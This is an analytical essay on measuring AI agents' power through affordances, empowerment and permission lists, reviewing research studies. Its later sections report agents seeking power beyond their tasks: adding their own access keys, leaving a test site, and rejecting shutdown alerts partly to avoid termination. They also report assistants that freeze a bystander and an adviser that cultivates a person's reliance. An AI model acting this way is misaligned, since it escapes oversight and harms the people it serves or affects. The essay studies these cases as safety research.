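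An intent can also be a probability distribution over outcomes, so an action can be an affordance without giving the agent control. If each button on the eight-lamp machine is meant to light one lamp at random, both buttons match their intents perfectly. They are affordances at every tolerance, although the agent has no influence over which lamp lights. The definition tests whether an action does what somebody expected of it, not whether the agent can choose between results.

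### Planning with fewer actions

An agent that considers only its affordances has fewer actions to examine. It can also plan as if each action did exactly what it was meant to do. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that, if every intent is within ε of the truth, this second shortcut costs the agent at most

2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

in value, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent could ever collect is 10. A tolerance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of no more than 1.8, but a tolerance of 0.1 gives a limit of 18, which is no guarantee.

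A second theorem covers an agent that has to learn what its affordances do from limited data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π|/δ) / 2n))

Here |AF| is the number of affordances, |Π| is the number of policies the agent might end up with, and n is the amount of data. With fewer affordances, the agent has less to learn and fewer ways to be misled by a small sample. But the formula has no term for the loss from leaving out an action the agent needs. With perfect intents and unlimited data, the limit falls to zero no matter how few actions remain, which can't be right in general.

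That drawback does appear in the experiments. In one, the agent moved around a 19-by-19 grid with walls. The chance that a move worked varied by square from 10% to 100%. The researchers gave the agent between 25 and 200 short records of random movement, let it estimate the effects of its affordances only, and compared the resulting plans with the best possible ones. With this little data, a medium tolerance gave the best plans. A loose tolerance left the agent with many moves it had barely observed, and a strict one removed moves it needed. As the data increased, longer lists of affordances did better.

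A list that is ideal for planning may therefore be too short for measuring power. A planner with little data is better off ignoring a door that opens only one time in ten, but a burglar who can keep trying has a 65% chance of getting through it within ten attempts.

### A language model as a guide to what is possible

In the 2020 work, the researchers had to specify the intents in advance, and the worlds were simple. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues use a large language model to list the affordances and predict their results. They call the combination a partial world model because it predicts results only for the listed actions.

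The definition also extends to many tasks. A robot's basic skills, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, are useful whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. Stacking a red block on a blue one is useful only for some jobs. An affordance is robust if, for a randomly drawn task, the probability that the action misses its intent by more than the tolerance is at most a small number δ.

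The paper makes two theoretical claims. One is that an agent which reliably completes long sequences of instructions must have a policy that encodes roughly what its afforded actions do. If its success rate is within ζ of the best possible on sequences of up to n steps, the typical error in the probabilities that one could recover from its policy is

φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

At ζ = 0.1, this is about 0.17 for sequences of 10 steps and 0.017 for sequences of 1,000. This fits the idea that know-how differs from luck, since a guess might succeed once but not through a thousand steps. The result assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to the two-halls example, where the agent can't go back.

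The other claim is that affordances speed up search. If only one sequence of five actions solves a task and the agent has 20 actions to choose from at each step, blind search takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. If the agent chooses only among four affordances that include the right actions, it takes 4⁵ = 1,024. If the affordances leave out a necessary action, the agent never succeeds. To prevent this, the researchers also give the omitted actions some probability and adjust it automatically. For sequences of length L, the adjustment multiplies the number of attempts by at most e(2L + 3), or about 35 in this example, so the agent would need at most about 36,000.

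The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to move colored blocks close together. The full model predicted the result of any action. The partial model first used the language model to list the possible actions. In a third version, a program supplied the correct list. The results below are for three blocks, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Search score | Simulations needed | Language model calls | Steps to finish |
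|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial model with correct list | 5 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

With five blocks, the robot earned an average reward of 1.56 when it carried out the partial model's plans, compared with 0.79 for the full model's. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84, although the partial model's results varied widely between runs.

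This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from four runs on one kind of task, and the full model might have caught up if the researchers had allowed more than four simulations. With three blocks, the partial model also made slightly more calls to the language model than the full model did, because it needed calls for the list as well as the predictions. The large saving came only with the correct list. In a separate illustration with a perfect model of the world, mistakes in the list alone made a short search fail.

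A measure of power based on such a list would have the same mistakes as the list. For example, if the language model's list omitted the arm's ability to sweep all the blocks off the table, the measure would omit it too.

### Which doors are affordances?

In the two-halls example, suppose the agent is in the right hall and the intent is to be in the third room. If we treat each of the million doors as a separate action, one door has a distance of 0 and the rest have a distance of 1. That one door is an affordance at every tolerance, including zero, even though the agent has no way to pick it out, because the definition compares the intent with what the door actually does. The definition therefore counts luck, as POWER does before we limit it to policies the agent knows.

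We can fix this by treating actions that the agent can't tell apart as a single action. The agent then has only one action in the right hall, opening some door, and where that door leads is a matter of chance.

| Intent | Doors that are affordances at a tolerance of 0.1, if each door is a separate action | Distance if "open some door" is the only action |
|---|---|---|
| Be in the third room | 1 | 0.999999 |
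| Be in the fourth room | 1 | 0.999999 |
| Be in the fifth room | 999,998 | 0.000002 |
| Be in any of the three rooms | 1,000,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the intent is a set of acceptable states, so the distance is the chance of ending up outside that set. Khetarpal and colleagues use a similar yes-or-no test when they train a program to recognize affordances.

At a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that can't tell the doors apart can get into the fifth room, or into some room or other, but not into the third or fourth. To include the third room, we would have to raise the tolerance to 0.999999. A hint that the door to the third room was one of ten red doors would also change the answer, because the agent would then have a new action, "open a red door", with a distance of 0.9.

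Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Logic of Affordances*, deal with indistinguishable things in another way. They treat an affordance as a relation between three things, an actor, an object and an environment:

φ ⊆ A × O × E

In the example of dunking a basketball, each player has properties such as height and agility, each ball has a diameter and a weight, and each playground is either suitable for basketball or not. The affordance relation contains every combination of player, ball and playground that makes a dunk possible. Even a tall, agile player can't dunk a 50 kg ball, or any ball on a playground without a hoop.

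The claim that a park affords fetching to dogs as a group is ambiguous. It could mean that some dog could fetch some stick there, or that every dog could fetch every stick there. The formalism separates these two meanings, and a park can satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

Two players in the example are both 181 cm tall and have professional agility, but only one can dunk. The other might have a knee injury that the description leaves out. Gruszczyński and colleagues therefore use ideas from rough set theory to define two approximations of the relation. The lower approximation contains a combination only if the affordance also holds for everything with the same description. The upper approximation contains it if the affordance holds for at least one thing with that description. If the players are described only by height and agility, both are in the upper approximation and neither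 is in the lower.

In the left hall, each door has its own label, so the agent can be certain where each one leads. In the right hall, all million doors have the same description. The upper approximation contains all of them, since any of them might lead to the third room, and the lower approximation contains none. A measure of what an agent can do at will needs the lower approximation, because the upper one again includes rooms the agent could reach only by luck.

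However, the lower approximation is also empty for the fifth room, since two of the million doors lead elsewhere. The formalism therefore puts a one-in-a-million chance and a near certainty in the same category, whereas a tolerance separates them. The formalism is also unfinished, since the researchers have defined the relations and ways of reasoning about them but leave a full logic to later work.

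### Is empowerment the breadth of an agent's affordances?

Counting affordances is an unreliable way to measure an agent's power, because many of them may lead to the same outcome. If we count doors, the right hall has a million affordances and the left hall has two. In the original version by Turner and colleagues, every position has the same number of actions, and the left hall's actions are split evenly between its two rooms. If each action were meant to do what it does, both halls would have the same number of affordances.

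Empowerment avoids this problem because it depends on outcomes. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of "the breadth and accessibility of the agent's affordance repertoire". Daniel Polani, who helped invent empowerment, co-wrote the paper. Its example is the opposable thumb, which greatly increased human empowerment by letting people grip and use many kinds of object.

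The description is exactly right in one case, when no chance is involved, each possible final state is a separate intent, and the tolerance is zero. The number of intents the agent could satisfy then equals the number of states it can reach, and empowerment is the logarithm of that number. The 999,998 doors to the fifth room therefore add only one state to the count.

Once outcomes are uncertain, breadth and empowerment can differ widely. For example, a machine might have three buttons and three lamps, with each button lighting its own lamp half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. At a tolerance of 0.5, the agent has three affordances, one for each lamp, but at 0.49 it has none. Its empowerment is 0.085 bits at either tolerance, which is low because the outcomes of the three buttons overlap so much. Empowerment has the advantage here because a tiny change in an arbitrary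 threshold can't reduce it to zero.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on what an action is meant to do. If a lamp always does the opposite of what its switch is labeled to do, the agent still has 1 bit of empowerment. But if "on" is meant to light the lamp and "off" is meant to darken it, neither action is an affordance at any tolerance below 1. Relabeling the switch would create two affordances without changing the wiring. Empowerment is the better measure of power here, at least for an agent that has worked out that the switch is backwards.

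An action's purpose can matter a great deal. People name affordances after purposes such as drinking or climbing, whereas empowerment does not depend on whether the outcomes matter to anyone.

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe affordances as actions whose effects the agent can perceive and bring about. The usual formula for empowerment also counts effects that the agent doesn't know how to bring about, as in the right hall. Christov-Moore and colleagues also note that an agent has no empowerment in a state it can never leave, which gives an agent that seeks empowerment a reason to avoid death. But an agent can have no empowerment and still be alive. Each of the five rooms has an empowerment of zero, yet in a more detailed model an agent shut in one might be able to read, eat and sleep there.

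### Adding up what an agent can achieve

We could instead build a score directly from intents. For each intent g, we find the agent's best chance of achieving it with any action a that it can identify, then add these chances together:

log₂ Σ max P(g | s, a)

If each separate room is one intent, the left hall scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In the right hall, an agent that can't tell the doors apart has chances of success of 0.999998, 0.000001 and 0.000001. These add up to 1, so it scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that knows which door is which scores 1.58 bits. The eight-lamp machine also scores 0, because its eight chances of one in eight add up to 1. So luck doesn't raise the score, and neither does a second door to the same room. The score is close to Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, which gives likely successes more weight than unlikely ones.

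The score still depends on which intents we include. Suppose the list contains every combination of the right hall's three rooms, such as "the third or the fourth" and "any of the three". For an agent that can't tell the doors apart, the chances of success for the seven combinations add up to 4, so it scores 2 bits even though it has nothing to choose between. This happens because one of the intents succeeds whatever the agent does, and the others overlap. To avoid it, we have to either use intents that exclude one another or subtract what would have happened anyway.

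Choosing intents also brings back the problem of choosing goals, although intents may seem more neutral than a reward function because they don't require the agent to want anything. Whoever writes the list decides whether to include the positions of a disconnected dial, and adding the chances with equal weight gives each position the same importance as a room.

A score based on single actions can also understate or overstate an agent's power. If a stiff door opens on one push in ten, opening it isn't an affordance at a tolerance of 0.1, though an agent that could keep pushing all afternoon would almost certainly get through. Five actions that each work nine times in ten are all affordances at that tolerance, but a plan that needs all five succeeds only 59% of the time. The 2026 work on language models partly handles this by giving intents to extended actions, such as picking up a block, which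 may consist of many small movements. We could likewise treat "keep pushing until the door opens" as one action. The maximum in the formula would then cover all the plans the agent could carry out, and most of the difficulty would be in working out what those plans are.

### Why a list of permissions isn't enough

AI safety researchers often use "affordances" differently, to mean the tools and access a system has. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment offers it. Examples include internet access and the number of people who use the system.

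They distinguish three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot saved on a disk in a cupboard keeps these.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. The chatbot on the disk has none.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can get for itself. A model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers can add them if it has a web browser and can find an online calculator.

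In this usage, affordances depend only on the surroundings. Connecting a system to the internet gives it a new affordance whether or not it can use a browser. Gibson's affordances also depended on the animal, so they are closer to contextual capabilities.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's affordances as the extent of its possible actions, and so its capacity to create desired outcomes. It treats affordances, intelligence and how strongly the AI pursues goals as separate contributors to the AI's agency. Its example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has "zero affordances". This is true only of the most complete form of the condition. Most patients can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. A list of his possible movements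 would have been almost empty, but he could produce a book because an assistant wrote down the letters.

Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that an AI system confined to an isolated computer can still influence the people who operate it. They add that limiting a system to the internet doesn't restrict it much, since the head of an organization could now do the whole job remotely.

A list of permissions can't measure how much power a system has. Suppose two agents are in a hall where each door leads to a different room. Both have permission to open any door, but one knows where each door leads and the other can't tell the doors apart, so only the first can choose its room. Permissions can also overlap. Access to a second web browser makes the list longer but adds almost nothing to what the system can do. Other permissions allow more together than they do separately. For example, a system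 can leak a company's confidential files by email only if it can both read the files and send messages.

The list also records what the system is allowed to do, which may differ from what it is able to do. An employee may be forbidden to enter the server room but still have a key to it. And if a system can use one permission to obtain others, as with the browser and the calculator, the initial list leaves out most of what the system can do.

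Permissions are still worth recording because developers can change them quickly, whereas changing what a trained system knows is much harder. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, and a gradual release in which a few trusted testers get access first. They also point out that offline training can greatly increase a system's absolute capabilities while its permissions stay the same. An auditor who checked only for new permissions would miss this increase, and the next small permission might let the system do far more than it would have before the training.

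## How is the power of working AI agents measured?

A list of permissions doesn't show how much an agent can do with them. POWER and empowerment are meant to measure this, but calculating either requires a list of states, a list of actions and the probability of each result. Nobody has these for an agent built on a language model, which reads text and acts by writing messages or commands.

An agent that uses websites sees pages of text, and many different texts can describe the same state. Its actions are texts too, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, it can write about 10⁹⁴ different messages of 20 fragments. We also don't know how likely a website or a colleague is to respond in a given way.

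An agent's power also depends on how people set it up. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents try to log in to the control panel of an online shop after finding the username and password on another page. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 when it couldn't. Any score therefore measures a model together with its memory, tools and instructions.

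### Estimating empowerment from recorded runs

Song and colleagues estimate empowerment from recordings of what agents did. They use a variant called effective empowerment:

E = average of log₂ [P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent took, and s\* is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The ratio measures how much knowing the action helps us predict s\*. Suppose an agent on a shop's home page has a 1 in 8 chance of soon being at the checkout, but a 1 in 2 chance once we know it clicked on the basket. If it reaches the checkout, the ratio is 4 and that step contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

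Since nobody knows these probabilities, the researchers train a program to estimate the ratio.

1. Turn each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Train the program to pick out what the agent really saw later from a batch of other observations, given only what it sees now.
3. Train it to do the same when it also knows the agent's action.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3, and average the differences.

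If the action has no effect on the future, knowing it doesn't help, and the average difference is close to zero.

Song and colleagues checked this method in two games small enough for a direct calculation. One was a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The estimates correlated with the directly calculated values at 0.80 to 0.94. In the grid, agents shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest and agents that could move the boxes scored highest.

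A language model then reworded the descriptions of the states. Direct counting treats every new wording as a new state, and its typical error in the grid was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for the new method. The results conflict for the Tower of Hanoi. In one comparison the new method has an error of 0.13 bits, but in another its average estimate is 0.025 bits when the true value is 0.295.

Small changes to an agent made a large difference to its empowerment. Agents that reasoned step by step before acting had 0.19 bits of empowerment in the grid and 0.29 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.01 and 0.09 for agents that didn't. Letting agents see their three previous steps raised their empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger versions of the Qwen2.5 model had more empowerment than smaller ones, but size had no clear effect in the Gemma and Llama models. Agents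 with more empowerment generally did better at the games.

The researchers then used WebArena, a set of realistic website copies on which agents carry out tasks. The results for three models on the copy of Reddit, a discussion site, were as follows.

| Model | Empowerment | Tasks completed | Reward, discounted for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 bits | 14.2% | 0.054 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 bits | 4.7% | 0.015 |
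| o3 | 0.39 bits | 17.1% | 0.032 |

On three of the four sites, the correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, although each site had only four models to compare. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suspect that the hard part there was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could be chance with so few points. Simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, correlated less strongly with reward.

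### Power or performance?

Effective empowerment doesn't take the maximum over all the ways an agent could behave, so it leaves out abilities that the agent doesn't use, which is the Megarian mistake. To reduce this problem, Song and colleagues give their agents many different goals so that their actions vary. The score therefore depends on the goals, although they don't appear in the formula. In the two-halls example, an agent whose tasks all led to the first room would score 0 in the left hall, even though it could open the other door. The score would also leave out any ability that an agent deliberately hid.

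The estimate doesn't give an agent credit for luck. An agent that has to open the doors in the right hall at random scores almost nothing there.

This makes the estimate closer to a measure of performance than of power, and Song and colleagues do propose it as a stand-in for general capability. They adapt a theorem that links effective empowerment to reward for far-sighted agents:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

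β describes how closely the agent's choices follow its reward, and e is about 2.72. J is the agent's average reward over randomly drawn goals, plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. An agent with high empowerment must therefore have a high J, but because of the bonus it need not earn a high reward. The theorem also assumes that the agent has some chance of reaching every state, which often isn't true.

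In the games, the researchers could also calculate the maximum empowerment that the rules allowed, which is what a perfect player would have. The agents achieved a smaller share of this maximum as the researchers added boxes or disks. An agent's own ability lies between its effective empowerment and the maximum, and it may be far from both. Nobody can calculate the maximum for a real website.

The estimate also counts trivial differences. τ-bench is a test in which agents handle customers' requests by calling software functions. On airline requests, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, with the largest model highest. On retail requests, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the order was reversed because the smaller models made many different invalid calls, and the estimate counted the different error messages that resulted.

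Song and colleagues conclude that the measure is less informative when every model does badly. But the small models did influence which error message came back. The messages raised the score because the description of the state included them, as it did the dial that controls nothing.

### Reaching further than the designers intended

On the Reddit copy, a version of Qwen2.5 scored about as high on empowerment as GPT-4o mini and o3 but did badly at its tasks. Song and colleagues found that it had left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit, apparently because it confused the two. They say this artificially inflated its score. That is true if the score is meant to predict task success, but the higher score makes sense as a measure of power, because the agent could reach the open internet.

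In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems that their developers had thought they couldn't reach, so a designer's list of reachable states can be incomplete. Recordings can reveal a missing state only after an agent has reached it.

Recordings can also show when an agent gains access to something. In the login experiment, typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, perhaps because a username is useless without its password. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could look for such jumps without listing every dangerous action in advance. However, a jump doesn't show whether the agent was supposed to gain that access, as it was in this experiment.

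### Taking more than the job requires

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) studies whether agents seek power, which it defines as trying to gain resources, escape oversight or avoid being shut down, beyond what the assigned task needs. The test puts a language model in charge of an isolated Linux computer and gives it ten jobs in one long conversation. For example, a power-seeking model asked to set up secure remote logins might also add its own key to the administrator's account so that it can get back in later.

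The researchers tested seven models with two warnings, used separately, together, or not at all. One warning said that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and the other said that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model did the ten jobs ten times under each of the four combinations, for 2,800 runs in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the records.

It flagged 51 jobs, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these and judged the other 11 harmless. After correcting for such errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated the following rates.

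| Model | Jobs with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% |

The threat of termination didn't increase the overall rate of flagged jobs. The judge flagged 2% of jobs when the models got neither warning and 1% when they got only the threat. It flagged 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

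As a check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge can spot blatant cases, but not whether it can spot subtle ones. The reviewers found no missed cases in a random sample of 51 unflagged jobs, or in others they read afterwards, and assumed that the rest were harmless. But finding none in a sample of 51 is compatible with nearly 6% of the unflagged jobs being missed cases, which would be about 150 jobs.

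The percentages measure how often a model tries to get more power than it needs, not how much power it has. Grok 4 Fast scored zero with the same access to the computer as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with no permissions could score high by repeatedly trying and failing to get some. An agent whose job was to take control of every computer in a company could do so and still score zero, because the job required it.

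The definition can also count actions that give the model no extra power. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired some scripts, then invented a second job for itself, analyzing a log file to list the most visited pages. The judge gave this the highest possible score for modifying the environment, one of the test's five kinds of power-seeking. But a list of popular pages hardly lets the model do anything it couldn't do before. Azarm and colleagues say that hallucination explains some of Gemini's flagged behavior, and that the model's score would have been lower if they had treated hallucination separately.

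In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 received half marks for self-preservation because it considered fixing earlier jobs to raise its pass rate above 70%, but didn't. In other runs it did fix them and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination, though the computer's owner would presumably want those jobs done too.

A judge could avoid much of this over-counting by also asking whether the extra action left the model able to do more afterwards. The judge would then count an unrequested login key but not a list of popular pages.

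The percentages leave out some behavior that seems to fit the definition. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert that told it to abandon its work and included a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers scored these refusals separately, as resistance to changes of goal.

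It's debatable whether these cases count as power-seeking. Claude interpreted the alerts as attempts to manipulate it, partly because they arrived as ordinary user messages, which were the only way the researchers could send alerts mid-conversation. A guard who refuses an order because he thinks it is forged isn't necessarily seeking power. But a system that nobody can stop has power over the people trying to stop it, whatever its reasons.

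### Helping one person at another's expense

When several people share an environment, increasing one person's power can reduce another's. A scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in 5-by-5 grids with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant trained to help only the user. The user and the bystander each try to reach a target square, and a new target appears whenever they succeed. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

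The researchers estimate how much the bystander's actions affect the state three steps later, and add this up over the whole run with later steps discounted. They compare the total J under the trained assistant with the total under an assistant that acts at random:

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

If D is positive, they say the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost power, for each kind of assistant.

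| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% is the most striking result. The assistants that inferred the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistants had less reason to freeze her, because their calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed she would move at random.

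Most of the other percentages are harder to interpret. If any drop counts, as the definition says, then an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would still lower her score in about half of the layouts by chance. The baseline is also a random assistant, and one that can freeze people presumably does so sometimes. This would lower the bystander's baseline score and might partly explain the 27%.

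In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant may eventually move the box, but the trained assistant never does, because the user gains nothing from it. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. But the bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant. Whether an assistant has taken power from someone or only failed to give it to her therefore depends on which comparison we use.

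The researchers also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets. In an office, an assistant like this would have to know what each bystander could do, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person.

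### An adviser that can only talk

An AI system can also reduce the power of the person it is helping. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives a mathematical model of an adviser that can only send messages. The person follows its advice in a fraction ε of her decisions and does what she would have done anyway in the rest. Her reliance changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

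δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message encourages it. Flattery, for example, might have a high η.

The advised person's power is what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says. This is stricter than Heitzig and Potham's measure, which uses a model of how others are likely to behave. In the paper's example, she repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, she always chooses the hard task. If an adviser always recommended the easy one, she would choose it in a fraction ε of rounds, so she can guarantee an average of only 1 − ε per round.

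The example assumes that the adviser is rewarded when she approves of it, and that people approve more of an adviser they rely on. A message that builds reliance lowers her approval by 0.1 in the current round. If she doesn't rely on the adviser yet, the message also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade during a session, and the discount factor is 0.95. In a session of 15 rounds, sending such a message in the first round gains about 0.097 of discounted approval, less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of 16 rounds it gains about 0.102, so the adviser's best policy is to start building reliance. With no limit on the session, it would do so for 64 rounds, until she followed its advice about 47% of the time.

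This suggests wiping the adviser's memory and resetting the person's reliance as a safeguard, before building that reliance becomes worthwhile for the adviser. Limiting each message's effect to the person's current level of reliance wouldn't help, because messages already stay within that limit and the level keeps rising. A fixed cap on ε limits her loss to the cap divided by (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, a cap of 1% limits her loss to 4, but a cap of 5% guarantees nothing, because its limit of 20 is also the most she could ever collect. Neither a cap nor a reset undoes the effects of advice she has already followed.

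The numbers in the example are illustrative, so they don't show that 15 messages is a safe length for a real conversation. The model also doesn't account for her possibly using the advice to make a better plan of her own. For instance, a driver told to turn left might realize there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. This omission could make the model overstate her loss, but the model could also understate it because it assumes her ability to make decisions alone doesn't change.

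An adviser can reduce her power without making her worse off. Suppose it always recommends the hard task, which she would have chosen anyway, so she still gets 1 in every round. But if she has come to follow its advice 47% of the time, she can guarantee only 0.53 per round, because she would follow bad advice just as often.
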